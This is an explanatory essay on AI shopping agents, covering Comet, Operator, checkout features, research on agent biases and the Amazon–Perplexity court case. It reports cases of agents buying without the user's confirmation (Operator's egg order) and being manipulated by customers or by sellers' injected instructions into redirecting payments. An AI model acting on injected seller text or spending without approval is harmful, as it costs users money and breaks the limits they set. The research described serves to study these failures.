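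Perplexity compares the Assistant to familiar browser functions such as filling in a saved address, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The comparison suits Jango much better, because the user had already chosen the product and the shop when Jango filled in the order form. A Comet user who asks for a kettle under $40 may leave the Assistant to choose the brand, size, seller and delivery option. A user who gives it the exact model to buy has delegated little more than placing the order.

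In a letter demanding that Perplexity keep its Comet Assistant out of Amazon's shop, Amazon (2025) warned that the Assistant might not select the best price or delivery method. That concern is reasonable, but Amazon has its own interest in what customers choose. Educated Guesswork notes that sellers pay for prominent placement in Amazon's search results, and that an agent could ignore these advertisements. A shopper may therefore have a good reason to rely on Comet rather than on Amazon's ranking.

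### Asking before paying

ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* lists three choices Comet users have for a task: they can browse without help, let the Assistant browse once, or authorise it to act whenever it detects an opportunity. A side panel shows the Assistant's actions as it works. The Assistant pauses and asks for explicit permission before it logs in to a site or completes a purchase.

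Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions* describes an "Always Allow" option that lets Comet Assistant act without asking for confirmation. Organisations can make this option available to their members. If a user's "Always Allow" setting also covers purchases, choosing it in March could authorise an order in October that the user has never seen.

When a shop has the customer's card on file, a click on the order button is often enough to complete the purchase. The only safeguard may then be that the software stops to ask the customer first, which it won't do if it doesn't detect that it is about to spend money.

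A payment company can provide a stronger safeguard by refusing to pay until the user has approved. PayPal describes a checkout of this kind in ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. The user picks a product from ChatGPT's suggestions, selects PayPal, logs in or confirms with a passkey (typically a fingerprint, a face scan or a device's PIN), and approves the payment and delivery details. ChatGPT can't complete the PayPal step by itself, so it can't pay without asking.

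Neither safeguard guarantees that the user will notice a mistake. But a checkout page showing a kettle, a price and an address is easier to judge than most of the computer commands that programmers approve, so a buyer probably has a better chance of catching an error than a programmer does.

### Checkout inside an assistant

Some shopping services send orders straight to a shop's computers, in a standard format the shop has agreed to accept, instead of clicking through its pages as Comet does. The assistant can't misread a page or press the wrong button, but it can buy only from shops that take part.

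OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. A user asked for, say, a handmade mug, looked through the suggestions, tapped "Buy" and confirmed the address and payment. The seller then charged the user and sent the mug.

The user chose the product, but ChatGPT decided which products and sellers to suggest. OpenAI said that when several shops sold the same item, the ranking took account of price, availability, quality and whether the shop offered Instant Checkout. Shops paid OpenAI a fee on completed purchases, so OpenAI earned more if people bought from shops that used the service. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect its product results, but a shopper would have no easy way to check this.

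In March 2026 OpenAI said that the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough, and that it would let shops use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. This moved ChatGPT's role back towards Jango's.

In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a feature in its shopping app that offers products Amazon itself doesn't sell. A customer picks one, taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, delivery charge and payment method. Amazon's software then goes to the brand's own website and fills in the order form. This is quite close to what Comet does, except that with Buy for Me the customer has already chosen the product and confirmed the order.

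Shops have objected to Buy for Me too. In January 2026 CNBC reported that some small retailers had found their products listed in Amazon's app without their consent, and that some had received orders for items they no longer stocked. Amazon said brands could ask to be removed. By then the service had grown from about 65,000 products to more than 500,000.

Google announced its version in November 2025. A shopper chooses a product, including its size and colour, and sets a target price. When the price falls to that level, Google sends a notification. If the shopper confirms, Google's software buys the product on the seller's website using Google Pay. In January 2026 Google and several large retailers announced a common standard for taking orders, which would let people buy things within Google's AI search and its Gemini assistant.

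Google's service uses a price limit, as Kasbah did, but the customer must confirm the purchase before it buys. Also in November 2025, Amazon introduced a feature that doesn't require this confirmation. A customer can tell Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to order an item automatically when its price drops to a chosen level, and Amazon notifies the customer afterwards. The software decides very little, because the customer has already set the product and the maximum price.

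The programs differ in which decisions they leave to the user.

| Program | Who chooses the product? | Who chooses the seller? | Who sets the price? | Must the user confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BargainFinder | User | User, from its list | Shop | User places the order |
| Jango | User | User, from the shops it consulted | Shop | User decides to order |
| Kasbah | User | Program | The two programs, within users' limits | Optional, and not in the 1996 trial |
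| Random Darknet Shopper | Program, at random | Program, at random | Seller | No |
| Comet's Assistant | Assistant, unless the user is specific | Assistant, unless the user is specific | Shop | Normally, before paying |
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | User, from its suggestions | User, from its ranking | Shop | Yes |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | User | User, by choosing a brand's product | Brand | Yes |
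| Google's checkout | User | User, from its listings | Shop, with a target set by the user | Yes |

Some newer programs decide less than older ones. In 1996, Kasbah's programs could settle a price and close a deal, whereas the big companies' checkouts mostly leave the choice and the final approval to the customer. Comet's Assistant is unusual because it can work from a vague request to choose both the product and the seller in an ordinary shop.

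Whether Comet's Assistant can keep operating on Amazon is still unsettled. In August 2026 the appeals court lifted an order that had barred it from the site, but Ropes & Gray notes that Amazon can still enforce its own terms of service.

### Purchases nobody asked for

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator was an early agent that used websites through its own browser, and Fowler had given it access to his account with the delivery company Instacart. He expected a list of prices, but Operator ordered a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees and a tip.

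Operator mistook a request to find eggs for a request to buy them, and it placed the order without asking Fowler to confirm it. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed and said it would improve it. The company had reason to expect such failures, since in its own tests before the release, Operator had asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases where it should have. A confirmation page showing the $31.43 total would almost certainly have stopped this purchase. OpenAI later replaced Operator with an agent inside ChatGPT.

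Shopping software sometimes acts on requests from someone other than the account holder. In January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had asked her family's Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, for a dollhouse and cookies. The speaker placed the order on her parents' account, and Amazon delivered a dollhouse costing about $170 and four pounds of cookies. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the girl's request on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Owners could prevent such orders by setting a spoken code for purchases.

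In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had let a version of Claude run a vending machine in the newspaper's office, where it was meant to make a profit by ordering stock and setting prices. Journalists talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. They were supposed to be its customers, but it accepted their suggestions about how to run the business. The journalists were trying to cause trouble, so the test shows that such an agent can be manipulated, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

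The security company Guardio tested Comet by telling it to buy an Apple Watch from a fake online shop. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reports that Comet sometimes refused, sometimes stopped at the checkout and asked the user to finish, and sometimes gave the user's details to the supposed scammers. When it completed the purchase, it followed the user's request but failed to detect that the shop was fake. A spending limit wouldn't have helped much, since the scammers would still have had the card details.

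### How often software completes a purchase

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many purchases agents complete, and the companies publish much less about that than about how often people use AI while shopping.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists of a large sample of conversations, found that 2.1% of messages were about products to buy. At roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 50 million. But someone who asks ChatGPT about a product may buy it in a shop, or not buy it at all.

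Adobe, which measures traffic to retail websites, reported that visits to American shops from AI assistants rose by 693% in the 2025 holiday season compared with a year earlier, from a small base. The figure includes people who clicked a link in an assistant to reach a shop. The software helped these people find the shop but did not necessarily buy anything for them.

Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, credited AI and agents with influencing 20% of sales in the same season, worth $262 billion. "Influencing" includes showing a customer a personalised recommendation, which online shops had done for years before language models, so the figure is much larger than the value of what shopping agents bought.

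Figures for Comet come closer to measuring delegation. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, a December 2025 paper by researchers from Perplexity and Harvard, analysed requests in which the Assistant had acted in the browser. The two largest specific uses, shopping for goods and help with courses, together made up 22% of these requests. The analysis still counts requests rather than orders, so shopping includes sessions in which the Assistant compared kettles but bought none.

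Walmart offers rare evidence about completed purchases. Wired reported in March 2026 that the company had sold some products inside ChatGPT, through Instant Checkout, and others through links from ChatGPT to its own website. According to a Walmart executive, people were about one-third as likely to buy the products sold inside the chat. The two groups of products may have differed in ways that affected sales, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap. People who bought inside ChatGPT still picked the product and confirmed the order themselves, so purchases in which the software chose what to buy were probably even rarer.

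## How well shopping agents serve the buyer

A user who asks for a kettle under $40 and receives one can't easily tell whether the agent passed over a better kettle on the same page. Researchers can find out by building a mock shop, where they know every option and can change one detail at a time. Their experiments reveal four kinds of failure:

- An agent can misread the request, as Operator did when it bought the eggs it was only supposed to find.
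- It can favour a product because of a feature of the page, such as the product's position or a label the shop has attached.
- A seller can manipulate it, for example with invented awards or hidden instructions.
- It can exceed a limit the user has set, such as a budget or a rule against buying without permission.

Most of the detailed results concern models from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

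### Clear requests and vague ones

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They copied listings from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. In each trial an agent looked at a screenshot of the page, explained its reasoning and put one product in the basket. No person reviewed the choice, and nobody paid for or received anything.

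Some trials tested whether the agent could follow a simple instruction to stay within a budget or find a particular colour or brand. The researchers ran each task 50 times per category with the products shuffled. The newest models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no mistakes.

An agent's choice is harder to judge when the request is vague, because the agent has to fill in what the user left out. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* offers models a choice between a cheaper three-star hotel and a more expensive four-star one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel regardless of the order of the options, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the more expensive one. Neither choice is wrong, but if a traveller states no preference, the model's preference decides which hotel they get.

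### Position and labels

To measure the influence of the page itself, Allouah's team generated 500 random versions of it for each category. Each version shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's endorsement) or a warning that few were left. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product.

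They fitted a standard model of choice, in which each advantage multiplies a product's odds by a fixed amount:

new odds = old odds × eᵇ

Here *b* is the strength of the advantage, estimated from the agent's choices. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label has a *b* of 1.897, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 6.7. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which the label raises to 6.7 to 9, a chance of about 43%.

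The table starts from the same 10% chance and makes one change at a time. The figures in the top row come from applying the formula to the team's estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

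All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

These results give limited support to the previous section's suggestion that a shopper might use Comet to avoid Amazon's paid rankings. The agents discounted advertisements slightly, but they responded strongly to the shop's endorsement and to which products it put in the top row.

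The team estimates that a seller whose product moved up to the top row could roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could add only about 17%. These estimates come from choices among different products, so they don't mean that an agent would pay double for the same kettle. In separate tests where one listing was slightly cheaper than the others and otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it only about 9% of the time, whereas the fitted formula would predict over 80%. Position probably matters most when the products are hard to compare.

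The agents also missed small differences in quality. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher but was otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and the older GPT-4o 71.7%. Mistakes became rarer as the differences grew, which limits the user's losses. For example, missing a 1% discount on a $40 kettle costs the user 40 cents.

Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. Telling it to put price first made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained. When the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, like those that shops send to assistants with built-in checkouts, the agents still favoured certain positions in the list.

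A provider could reduce the problem by showing the model the same products in several orders and buying the one it picks most often. The provider would pay for the extra computation, while the user bears most of the loss from a poor choice.

A model update can change these biases abruptly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues describe the same general pattern, including position effects that differ between models, in a later poster also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The poster features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. The biases therefore seem to have persisted through at least one generation of models, though not necessarily at the same strength.

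### When sellers have agents too

An agent in the mock shop could see all eight products at once. In a market where an agent has to ask sellers for details, it must also decide which ones to contact and when to stop looking.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated such a market at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 buying agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each imaginary customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The buying agent searched, exchanged messages, received offers and paid without consulting anyone. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

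benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

The customer's benefit is fit times value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants live music and a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average. A restaurant that has both and charges $10 gives a benefit of $12. If the restaurant turns out to have no music, the customer loses $10.

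When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than they would have by always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring the extras.

But longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and its results didn't improve either.

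One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited for other offers. Every model chose the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third was often never chosen. Accepting the first offer does no harm when the offers are equal, but an agent that doesn't wait can't check whether they are. Kasbah's programs sometimes made a similar mistake. If real agents behave this way, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

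### Whether people choose any better

Shops charge for prominent positions because human shoppers respond to them. Allouah and colleagues didn't test people, but they note that earlier research found that rankings and endorsements also sway people, and that the agents' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for human shoppers. A biased agent might still choose better than a tired person who looks at only three kettles before buying one.

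*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares shopping agents with people. It uses software that sits between an agent and a shopping site and alters what the agent sees, by changing a price or adding a claim that a product is popular. In over 80,000 experiments with 17 models, the agents responded much more strongly than people to the order of products, price, ratings and persuasive messages.

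Some of this behavior can help the user, such as responding strongly to price when the user is on a tight budget. But the agents also consistently responded to a slogan when two products were otherwise the same, which does nothing for the user.

A later comparison is more favorable to the agents. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on real shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low position on the page did less to reduce their chance of inspecting a product. But they had an odd weakness of their own, skipping products in the middle of the list.

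The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. An agent is more likely than a person to look at a product far down the page, because scrolling is tedious for people but easy for a program. It may still use a cruder rule than a person would to choose among the products it finds. Wadi and Ma also found that position affected the final choice mainly when the model did little reasoning, and a provider can save money by running a model that way.

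A theoretical argument also supports letting the agent decide alone. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI that either shows a shopper the two best products or picks the best one. A shopper who sees both may switch to the worse product because of how the two look side by side, even though the AI ranked them correctly. Letting the AI choose removes this error. But the paper assumes the AI already knows how much each shopper would pay for quality, and with hotels the AI models evidently had to guess. The effect on shoppers as a whole also depends on how the market adjusts.

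Even if agents were no more biased than people, their biases would affect sellers differently, because one model may shop in the same way for millions of users whose own choices would vary. A seller that works out what a popular model tends to choose can gain sales across all its users. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. None of the three ever chose certain brands of stapler.

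### Sellers who write for the software

Allouah's team tested how much a seller could gain this way. They picked one product in each category and had a second model rewrite its description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They then ran the same 200 trials with the old and new descriptions.

The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. The new wording wasn't dishonest, and a clearer description can help a buyer. But the phone cover hadn't changed, so much of its gain came from wording that made one model more likely to choose it.

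Bansal and colleagues had some of their simulated businesses use dishonest methods. These businesses claimed restaurant awards they hadn't won, invented satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at competitors. The most aggressive put fake official instructions to the agent in their descriptions, a technique called *prompt injection*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of this manipulation, and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored most of the marketing but sometimes followed the strongest injected instructions. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate, and injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. A user is unlikely to know which kind of model a shopping service runs, particularly if the provider switches to a cheaper one.

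In *Project Vend*, Anthropic tested the reverse situation, in which the agent is the seller and its customers manipulate it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It could search the web, talk to customers on the office messaging system and set prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

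Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the project's second phase, reports that the AI shopkeeper had earlier lost money and that employees had goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. According to The Decoder, the business became profitable with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and better tools, but it remained open to manipulation and prone to legal errors.

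Like the journalists with their vending machine, the employees were trying to trick the agent. But the loss was easy to notice because a shop has accounts and a profit target, while a household that overpays slightly for kettles and toothpaste has no such figures to check.

### Bargaining on both sides

A shopping agent that knows the user's budget can end up paying more than it needs to. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models bargained with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. If the budget was at or above the retail price, buying agents tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. The discounts they obtained with the largest and smallest budgets differed by nearly 9%. A user who allows "up to $40" may therefore pay $39 for a kettle that the seller would have sold for $36.

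Setting a very low budget is a risky solution because weaker models then tended to get stuck in unproductive negotiations. An agent can instead raise its offer gradually, as Kasbah's programs did.

Slow negotiation can also hurt businesses that delegate purchasing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents bargaining over supply contracts with a mathematically ideal bargainer. When the seller made the first offer, the agents reached a deal 99.4% of the time and secured 96.1% of the possible gains, but they needed about three rounds instead of one and a half. After losses from delay, they kept 65.8% of the gains, compared with 92.9% for the ideal bargainer. An extra round would delay someone buying a kettle by only a few seconds. These figures combine both sides' gains, so they don't show whether the buyer got a fair share.

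Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the only one of these bargaining experiments in which people exchanged real goods. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person got $100 and an agent, which traded with the other agents on the office messaging system. The agents chose the goods, the trading partners and the prices. Nobody could correct the agents or approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend this arrangement for real use.

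The company ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to actual exchanges. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and all of them used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In two of the other versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did worse than those represented by Opus. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic estimates that, across all the deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for a given item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The buyer's $2.45 is roughly 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63, but this larger gap isn't adjusted for differences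 in what they bought.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions, at least in this market.

The participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Unlike ordinary shoppers, they could compare their results from all four versions, but they didn't know which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

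With only 28 people, that split could easily be due to chance, and some of them may have cared more about what they got than what they paid. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if customers decide the better one is worth paying for. Whether it is worth paying for depends on the price of the service, since saving $2.45 on each purchase wouldn't justify a $3 fee.

One participant did notice a mistake when his agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Claude had evidently learned his tastes from the short interview, but not which things he had. He would almost certainly have refused if the agent had asked him first.

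### Staying within limits

Recent models seem to respect a simple spending limit. They kept to a stated budget in the Columbia-led tests, and Cherep and colleagues found that models treated a preference such as a tight budget almost as a hard rule. Weaker models are less dependable. In Bansal's simulated market, the small open model Qwen3-14b bought excessively, with no apparent method of choosing.

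A price limit is easy to enforce without trusting the agent, because ordinary software can block a payment that is too large. A limit on when the agent may buy without asking is harder to enforce. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests agents with instructions that push them towards buying, in which the user has delegated the purchase and doesn't want interruptions unless they are truly necessary. The agent can stop at a recommendation, a shortlist, the basket or the checkout, or it can buy.

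The paper's safeguard is a second, cheaper model that reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, so the instruction to avoid interruptions can't influence it. If it judges that the information doesn't justify a purchase, a separate program lets the agent do no more than ask the user to confirm. For example, if someone with a nut allergy asks for biscuits and the listing doesn't mention nuts, the agent might buy them to finish its task, but a working safeguard would make it ask first.

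### What a receipt can reveal

A user who checks a purchase afterwards usually has a receipt showing the product, seller and price, which is enough to detect some failures but not others.

| Failure | What the receipt reveals | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | A wrong or duplicate item | The product itself, if the listing was vague |
| Bias towards page features | Nothing unusual | The rejected options, with their prices, positions and labels |
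| Manipulation by a seller | At most, an unfamiliar seller | The text the agent read, and the rejected options |
| Exceeded limit | A price that is too high, or an order the user never approved | All the orders together, if the budget covers several |

The buyer of the second snowboard could see the problem just by looking at it. But the owner of the bicycle that Haiku sold for $38 would have seen a reasonable price for a broken bicycle, and a receipt would not have shown that it could have sold for $65.

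A record of rejected options would help the user notice a loss, such as an identical kettle that was available for $5 less, but it wouldn't show that the agent chose the more expensive kettle because of its place on the page. Researchers established that sort of cause only by shuffling the same products hundreds of times. And if an agent accepts the first offer without waiting for others, its record contains no rejected offers to compare.

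An agent's own explanation isn't a reliable guide to why it chose a product. The agents in Allouah's study had to explain each choice, and a product's position on the page still affected what they bought. An explanation may correctly cite a kettle's high rating but omit why the agent chose it over another kettle with the same rating.

### What mock shops leave out

In most of these experiments, nobody spent money, used the product or sent it back. An agent that always buys the kettle with the best rating scores well in a mock shop, even if that kettle would leak after a month. Allouah's agents also couldn't open product pages, where a person might learn that the kettle doesn't fit under the tap. Project Deal involved real goods, but the traders were colleagues spending money their employer had given them, and some of them cared most about seeming nice.

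Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that neither the agents nor the market in their simulation learned from earlier sales. A real restaurant that lies about its awards may get bad reviews and lose its regular customers, so the simulation could exaggerate how much sellers gain by lying. But a real seller can try thousands of descriptions on the same model and keep whatever works, while Allouah's seller got only one attempt. That seller's competitors also didn't respond. If every seller rewrote its listings, the gains might cancel out, or buyers might end up with pages written entirely for software.

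Return rates would be better evidence. If people return a larger share of what their agents choose than of what they choose themselves, the agents are probably serving them badly. Shops already record returns, but they can make this comparison only if they know which orders agents placed, and Comet doesn't reveal this.

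## Whose act it is when software shops

Perplexity could have made Comet's Assistant identify itself to Amazon, which would then have blocked it. Perplexity chose not to, and since November 2025 the two companies have been in court over who enters Amazon's computers when a customer's software shops there.

Whether a shop allows shopping agents is a separate legal question from who makes the contract when an agent places an order. A shop that bans agents can object to an agent's visit and still expect the customer to pay for the kettle the agent bought.

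### The auction bots of 2000

Website owners were suing bot operators long before language models existed. Bidder's Edge ran a site where people could search many online auctions at once. To keep its listings current, it used bots that sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay blocked the internet addresses the requests came from, but Bidder's Edge routed them through other computers to hide their source. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay sued for *trespass to chattels*, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers.

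Bots run by Bidder's Edge accounted for no more than about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California still ordered the company to stop, largely because other companies might have copied it, and all their bots together could have slowed or crashed the site.

California's Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2003. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, a case about a former employee's mass emails to Intel staff, the court required harm to the computers or how they worked. An agent looking for one kettle probably loads about as many pages as a person would, so Amazon might struggle to meet that test.

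In 2000 there was little doubt that the searching was Bidder's Edge's own act, because the company ran the bots to fill its own database before any particular user had asked for anything. With Comet, the customer has an Amazon account, asks for a kettle and runs the browser, while Perplexity's servers choose what to click.

### Amazon's case and Perplexity's answer

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not let Perplexity's AI products use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant with a *user-agent string*, a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, after technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop had failed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity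 of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). For the federal claim, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

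Some of Amazon's objections concern the quality of the shopping. In its letter, Amazon complained that Comet didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery, though doing so can save time and reduce shipments. A customer who dislikes this can stop using Comet, so it seems a weak reason for a court to intervene.

Amazon's complaints about security are more serious. In its letter, Amazon said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, and disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also argued that it couldn't manage the risks of an agent that hid from it. This second objection would be fair even if the agent behaved well, because a shop can't take extra care with software visits it can't identify.

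Perplexity answered that its computers had never entered Amazon's, and that any intent to enter password-protected areas, such as the checkout, was the user's because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers played an active role by directing what the Assistant did there, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

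On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon was likely to win. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), her reading means that an agent could break the law by entering an account against the website's wishes, even with the account owner's permission.

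The order never took effect. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed one brief together (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed another with allies including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)).

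Both briefs asked the court to reverse the injunction. The Knight Institute's brief with the ACLU urged the judges to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. If entering a website against its owner's stated wishes were enough for a hacking claim, site owners could also use a criminal statute against a researcher's data-collection program or a browser feature they disliked.

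### Why the user's computer mattered

When the appeals court heard the case in June, the judges seemed unsure how to describe what Comet does. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

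On 4 August, the court set aside the injunction because the judges thought Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The decision, written by Judge Milan Smith, did not depend on whether an agent can have intent.

They relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, under which "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. With Comet, only the user's browser contacts Amazon's computers. Amazon's expert had conceded in the lower court that Perplexity made no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

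The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that the user was the one using the tool.

The judges also considered what would happen to users if Amazon were right. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, a person who asked Comet for a kettle might have helped it commit a crime. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this. Under the *rule of lenity*, when courts have real doubts about what a criminal law covers, they decide against liability.

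This is a good reason not to stretch a hacking law, but it is less convincing as an account of who was in control. The Law Commission's test for remote driving depends on who works the controls. By that test, Perplexity's servers look much like a driver, because they choose each click. The court, however, looked mainly at which computer sent the requests to Amazon.

The difference could decide a case about a very similar product. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's computers, so the shop received requests from those computers instead of from the user's home. Although the user gave the same sort of instruction and watched similar shopping, a court following the Comet decision might well find that OpenAI had accessed the shop's computers.

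The decision seems weakest on the California law, which defines access more broadly to include "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity's instructions cause input to reach Amazon, in an ordinary sense. The judges answered that the law still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. But an act can have more than one cause. When a user has the software search for a kettle, Perplexity still causes the click on a particular one.

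The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They thought customers who had a poor experience shopping through the Assistant would blame it, since they had chosen to use it. They believed an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### The key to the safe-deposit box

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks in one place. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it ran a promotion that sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

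The court held that the users' permission was not enough after Facebook's letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, which can eject a customer's friend for carrying a shotgun even if the customer lent the friend the key to a safe-deposit box.

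On this reasoning, Amazon seems to have a strong case, because it had told Perplexity to stay off its site and Perplexity kept sending its software in with customers' logins.

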